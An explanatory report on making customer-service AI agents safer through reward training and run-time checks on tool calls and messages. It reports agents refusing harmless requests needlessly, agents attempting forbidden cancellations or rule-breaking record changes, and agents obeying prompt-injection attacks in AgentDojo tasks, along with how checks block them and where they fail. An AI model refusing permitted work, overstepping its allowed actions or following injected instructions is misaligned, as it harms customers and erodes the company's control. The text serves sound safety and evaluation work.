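But the harm from refusals is easy to miss. A count of dangerous answers leaves out the customer who gives up in the queue and guesses her dose. Needless calls also make the queue longer for people with urgent questions. And comparing the expected harm of answering with that of handing over assumes that the agent can estimate its own chance of error. *Act or Escalate?* found that underconfident models hand over decisions they could handle, which is a fault in the model and doesn't improve safety.

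The loss of helpfulness was often avoidable. In Shen's repair task, useful work rose along with compliance. A loss can reasonably be called a distortion if another way of training the same model gives at least as much safety and more help. The refusals that Jampani and colleagues got by rewarding only the answer were a distortion by this test, because requiring a correct plan reduced both unsafe answers and refusals. Most of the missing calendar events in Yu's travel tasks were probably distortions too, since the customers had asked for those events.

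The results of Mu and colleagues are harder to judge because neither model was better on both measures. The model trained on human safety rankings gave no unsafe answers but refused 15.3% of harmless requests, while the one trained with a rule-based reward gave 2.7% unsafe answers and refused 3.0% of harmless requests. The test prompts were harder than ordinary customers' questions, but if the same rates held at a pharmacy where 1% of 10,000 customers ask something dangerous, the more cautious model would prevent about three unsafe answers and needlessly refuse some 1,200 more customers, or roughly 450 for each unsafe answer prevented. That may be acceptable if the unsafe answer is a double dose and the refused customer reaches a pharmacist within minutes, but it isn't if the answer was merely rude or the refused customers have nobody else to ask. A company can accept more needless refusals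 on some topics than on others, but to do so it has to measure both rates separately for each topic.

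## What a reward cannot guarantee, and checks made at run time

A reward can only make dangerous answers rarer, and whether the remaining risk is tolerable depends on how many customers the agent serves. An agent that gives dangerous dosing advice in 0.01% of conversations does so about 100 times in a million, and a refund cannot reverse the harm to a customer who takes a double dose.

For an agent with a million conversations a year, the rate of dangerous answers has to fall below one in a million before the expected number drops below one a year. In Rad and colleagues' simplified model of GRPO, lowering the rate from one in 10,000 to that level takes ten times as much total training, even with a perfect judge. The company would then need about three million test conversations without a dangerous answer to confirm the result with 95% confidence. Even at a rate of one in ten million, the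 agent would have about a 10% chance of giving at least one dangerous answer that year.

Other safeguards can act after the agent has chosen its words or its tool call. The expected number of injuries is then

$$N \times p \times m \times q$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations, $p$ the share in which the agent attempts something dangerous, $m$ the share of those attempts that a run-time check misses, and $q$ the share of missed attempts that lead to injury before anyone can step in. With a million conversations, $p = 0.0001$, $m = 0.05$ and $q = 0.6$, the expected number is 3, compared with 60 if there is no check.

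The company has to measure $m$ on the errors that remain after training. Suppose an untrained agent gives 2,000 dangerous answers in a million conversations, and a judge detects 1,900 of them. If training with that judge removes only those 1,900, 100 remain, and the same judge would miss all of them at run time. The run-time check should therefore work differently from the training judge.

### Fixed checks on tool calls

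A run-time check on a tool call is an ordinary program between the agent and the company's records. When the agent proposes to cancel a booking, the program looks up the booking, tests it against a rule, and either runs the call or returns an error with the reason. After an error, the agent can try something else.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four such checks for the airline tasks of τ²-bench. They block ineligible cancellations, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to a record that the agent has not read. Without them, 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures left the wrong records, and no tool reported an error. The checks raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the checks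 handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16.

Individual checks varied widely in quality. Judging by the reference solutions, the program was right to block all 161 of the cancellations it blocked, but only 2 of the 42 baggage changes it blocked. In the shop, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, extra checks did not improve results.

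Blocking a call doesn't ensure that the agent recovers. In one airline task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Elkoussy and Perez found that ending the conversation after repeated violations gave the worst compliance for four of seven models, because the agent had no chance to recover. Their gentler setting blocks a call once with a warning, then allows the identical call if the agent repeats it. This is unsuitable when the harm is unrecoverable. In that case, the program should keep blocking the call and offer another route, such as a transfer to a colleague.

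Reddy and colleagues also let a call through if the check crashes. This avoids false blocks, but a call that could do unrecoverable harm should wait until the check works again.

### Turning written rules into checks

Yu and colleagues automated much of the rule-writing with NOMOS, a program that converts a company's written rules into run-time checks. A language model reads each sentence and proposes the tools to guard and the condition that should block them. "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", for example, becomes a check on the tool that changes flights. The model makes five sets of proposals, and NOMOS keeps the rules that pass structural tests and appear in most of the sets.

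The structural tests matter because a program enforces a badly written rule literally. The shop's instructions say to authenticate customers first, and the resulting rule blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate customers. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the tests, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work. They also replay the rules over old conversations to find ones that look sensible but block legitimate work. One such rule, for a phone company, would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

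At run time, the checks rely only on tool results and the customer's own messages, so the agent can't get a tool call approved by claiming that the customer agreed. Each decision takes microseconds and needs no language model.

The share of completed record changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on shop tasks. If one "yes" is allowed to cover several announced changes, the starting figures are lower (36.8% and 13.6%), but the reductions remain large. Missing confirmations caused 61% of the airline blocks and 84% of the shop blocks.

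The airline agent also became more consistent. Its average success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, and the share of tasks it solved in all five attempts rose from 20% to 32%, so the ratio of the second figure to the first rose from 0.51 to 0.67. The gains for two, three and four successes in a row were statistically significant, but the gains in the average rate and in the share solved all five times could be due to chance. In the shop, task success did not change significantly.

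The cost can be much higher elsewhere. Yu and colleagues also tested such checks on AgentDojo's tasks, with and without attacks:

| Work | Successful attacks, without and with checks | Harmless tasks completed, without and with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Office | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Team chat | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

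The 76-point loss in team chat comes from rules that allow the agent to act only on people, links and channels that the user has named. To summarize an article that a colleague posted, the agent must open a link the user never typed, and the program cannot distinguish this from an attack. The loss should be smaller for a pharmacy, because customers usually name the order or address they want changed.

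### When the harm is in the words

Five of the 140 travel attacks succeeded despite the checks, and four of those needed only a recommendation in the agent's reply. Yu and colleagues state that their method does not cover rules about what an agent may say. It does not cover the double-dose advice either, because the agent writes that advice without calling a tool.

Some harmful statements depend on an earlier tool call. One of the shop rules blocks access to customer and order details until the agent has identified the customer. If the agent has never loaded an address, it can't read that address out to a stranger. But blocking a lookup would not prevent the agent from giving dosing advice, because it can produce that from what it learned in training.

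#### Screening messages before the customer sees them

A company can hold each message until a second model has read it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tests a similar check on record changes, where a separate language model reads the conversation and approves or blocks each call. This check raised the share of tasks solved on all four attempts by 12 percentage points, compared with 4 when the acting agent reviewed its own calls. A separate model may therefore also be better than the agent at reviewing messages, although the experiment did not test this.

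When Yu and colleagues built their own version of this method, conversations took 74% longer on average than with fixed checks. The method needed about 1.4 extra model calls per conversation, whereas screening every message could need twenty in a long one. With a smaller local model as the reader, the agent solved 16% of airline tasks in all five attempts, half the share it solved with fixed checks.

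False alarms are easier to manage if the company screens only risky topics. The judge considered earlier, which flags 5% of harmless conversations, would wrongly stop about 50,000 in a million. If it screened only the 10,000 conversations about doses, it would wrongly stop about 500, or about 3,000 if it flagged 30% of safe dose answers. Pharmacists could review that many in a year. *DreamGuard* (2026), a run-time check for agents' actions, has a "hold" verdict as well as "pass" and "block". A hold could send a doubtful draft to a pharmacist while the agent continues with the delivery.

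A fixed program can also check part of a message. Elkoussy and Perez define a rule that every name, file path and number in an answer must have appeared in a tool result, and they test it on questions about computer code. At the pharmacy, such a rule could catch "take 10 mg" if no record contained that number. It would miss "take a double dose", which contains no number, and wrong advice that uses a number from the records.

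#### Fixed wording and follow-up corrections

For a few named topics, the company can replace the agent's answer with text that a pharmacist has approved. Most of the remaining risk is then that the program misses the topic or chooses the wrong text. For example, a customer who asks whether to "catch up tonight" may not mention a dose or a medicine, and a customer who has already taken two tablets needs different help from one who is about to. The program also has to screen the agent's next message, since the agent could contradict the approved text.

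If a dangerous message gets through, a correction can still help within the reliance interval. Suppose the pharmacy's agent gives dangerous advice at 2 p.m. and the customer plans to take the tablets at 9 p.m. A review that finds the message by 6 p.m. leaves three hours to reach her. If the pharmacy reaches 80% of such customers in time, the other 20% remain at risk. The pharmacy needs a record of what it told each customer and a working phone number, because an email read the next day would come too late.

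### Confirmations, delays and undo periods

A company can also change the product so that a mistake no longer causes unrecoverable harm. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) adapted shop tasks from τ-bench to an environment where every change is final because no operation restores an earlier state. A real shop could add such an operation, or wait an hour before passing a cancellation to the warehouse.

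A confirmation step works if the customer can recognize the mistake. She will probably notice that the agent has written Wednesday instead of Thursday, but she can't be expected to notice a wrong dose if she asked the agent because she didn't know the right one. Strict confirmation can also keep the agent from helping. In Yu and colleagues' system, each attempted change uses up one confirmation. When a booking failed because of a formatting error, the agent retried without asking again. The check blocked the retry, and the agent transferred the customer to a person, although another "yes" from the customer would have been enough.

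A delay postpones an action's effect, while an undo period lets the action take effect but keeps what is needed to reverse it. Both help only if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose an agent wrongly closes 100 accounts a year, and customers notice 60 of the closures within a day and 95 within thirty days. If the company erases the data after one day, 40 customers lose it permanently, compared with 5 if it waits thirty days.

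Waiting can cause harm too. If a customer asks the company to delete her address because a former partner is looking for her, she needs it hidden immediately. The company can block all access first and erase the data later.

These changes leave fewer harms for the reward to prevent. With a reliable undo period, most mistaken account closures need only a penalty that matches the cost of repair, not a safety floor. The agent then has less reason to avoid account closures altogether. Some penalty must remain, because if the agent closed twice as many accounts by mistake, twice as many customers would miss the deadline to undo the closure. The training simulator has to include the same undo tool and deadline, and the developer has to revise the reward if the company later removes them. Dangerous advice and disclosed addresses stay under the safety floor.

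### Training with the check switched on

If the company will use a run-time check, there is one good reason to train the agent with it. *Reason Less, Verify More* shows that an agent can get stuck after the check blocks an action. Practice with blocked actions could teach the agent to ask for a missing confirmation or offer another option.

Research on simpler agents supports this approach in some settings. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program removed risky moves from an agent's choices while the agent learned to cross a grid with lava. The agent earned high rewards early with few violations, while an unprotected agent kept entering the lava throughout training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) adds that agents need fewer attempts to learn when they explore only safe states. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025)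 proves that, under its assumptions, filtering need not lower the performance an agent eventually reaches. That result covers the agent and filter together, so it doesn't show that the agent would be safe without the filter.

Avoiding accidents during training matters less for a service agent, whose training customers are simulated. A greater concern is that the agent may learn to rely on the check. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained with a check performed worse once it was removed than an agent trained without one, even when each blocked action carried a 100-point penalty. This may be because the penalty came well before the accident it was meant to prevent, which made the danger harder to learn. The problem may be smaller in customer service, where a forbidden cancellation is already a violation when the agent proposes it.

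*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also warns against removing a check suddenly, because agents come to rely on it too heavily. It proposes applying the check less and less often, so that the agent gradually experiences the consequences of its own choices. Developers can do this with simulated customers and switch the check back on for real ones.

An agent's reliance on the check matters even if the check stays on permanently. If the reward depends only on the final records, an agent that tries a forbidden cancellation, gets blocked and then finishes correctly earns the same reward of 1 as an agent that never tried. Training then does nothing to reduce the attempts. If the agent makes such attempts in 5% of a million conversations and the check misses one in 1,000, 50 forbidden cancellations go through, compared with one if training had reduced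 the attempts to 0.1% of conversations.

The reward should therefore count the attempt whether or not the check stops it. Yu built the preference pairs from conversations recorded with the check off, then replayed the calls through the check to find the violations. Training made the check intervene much less often, but Yu still recommends keeping it in use. A developer could train the agent further with the check on, so that the agent also learns what to do after the check refuses a call.

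*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) offers some evidence for combining reward training with fixed limits. Agents trained on the costs of the whole supply chain and held within fixed limits did best, followed by untrained agents with the same limits. Agents trained only on their own local costs did worse than untrained ones, so the benefit of training depends on what the reward measures.
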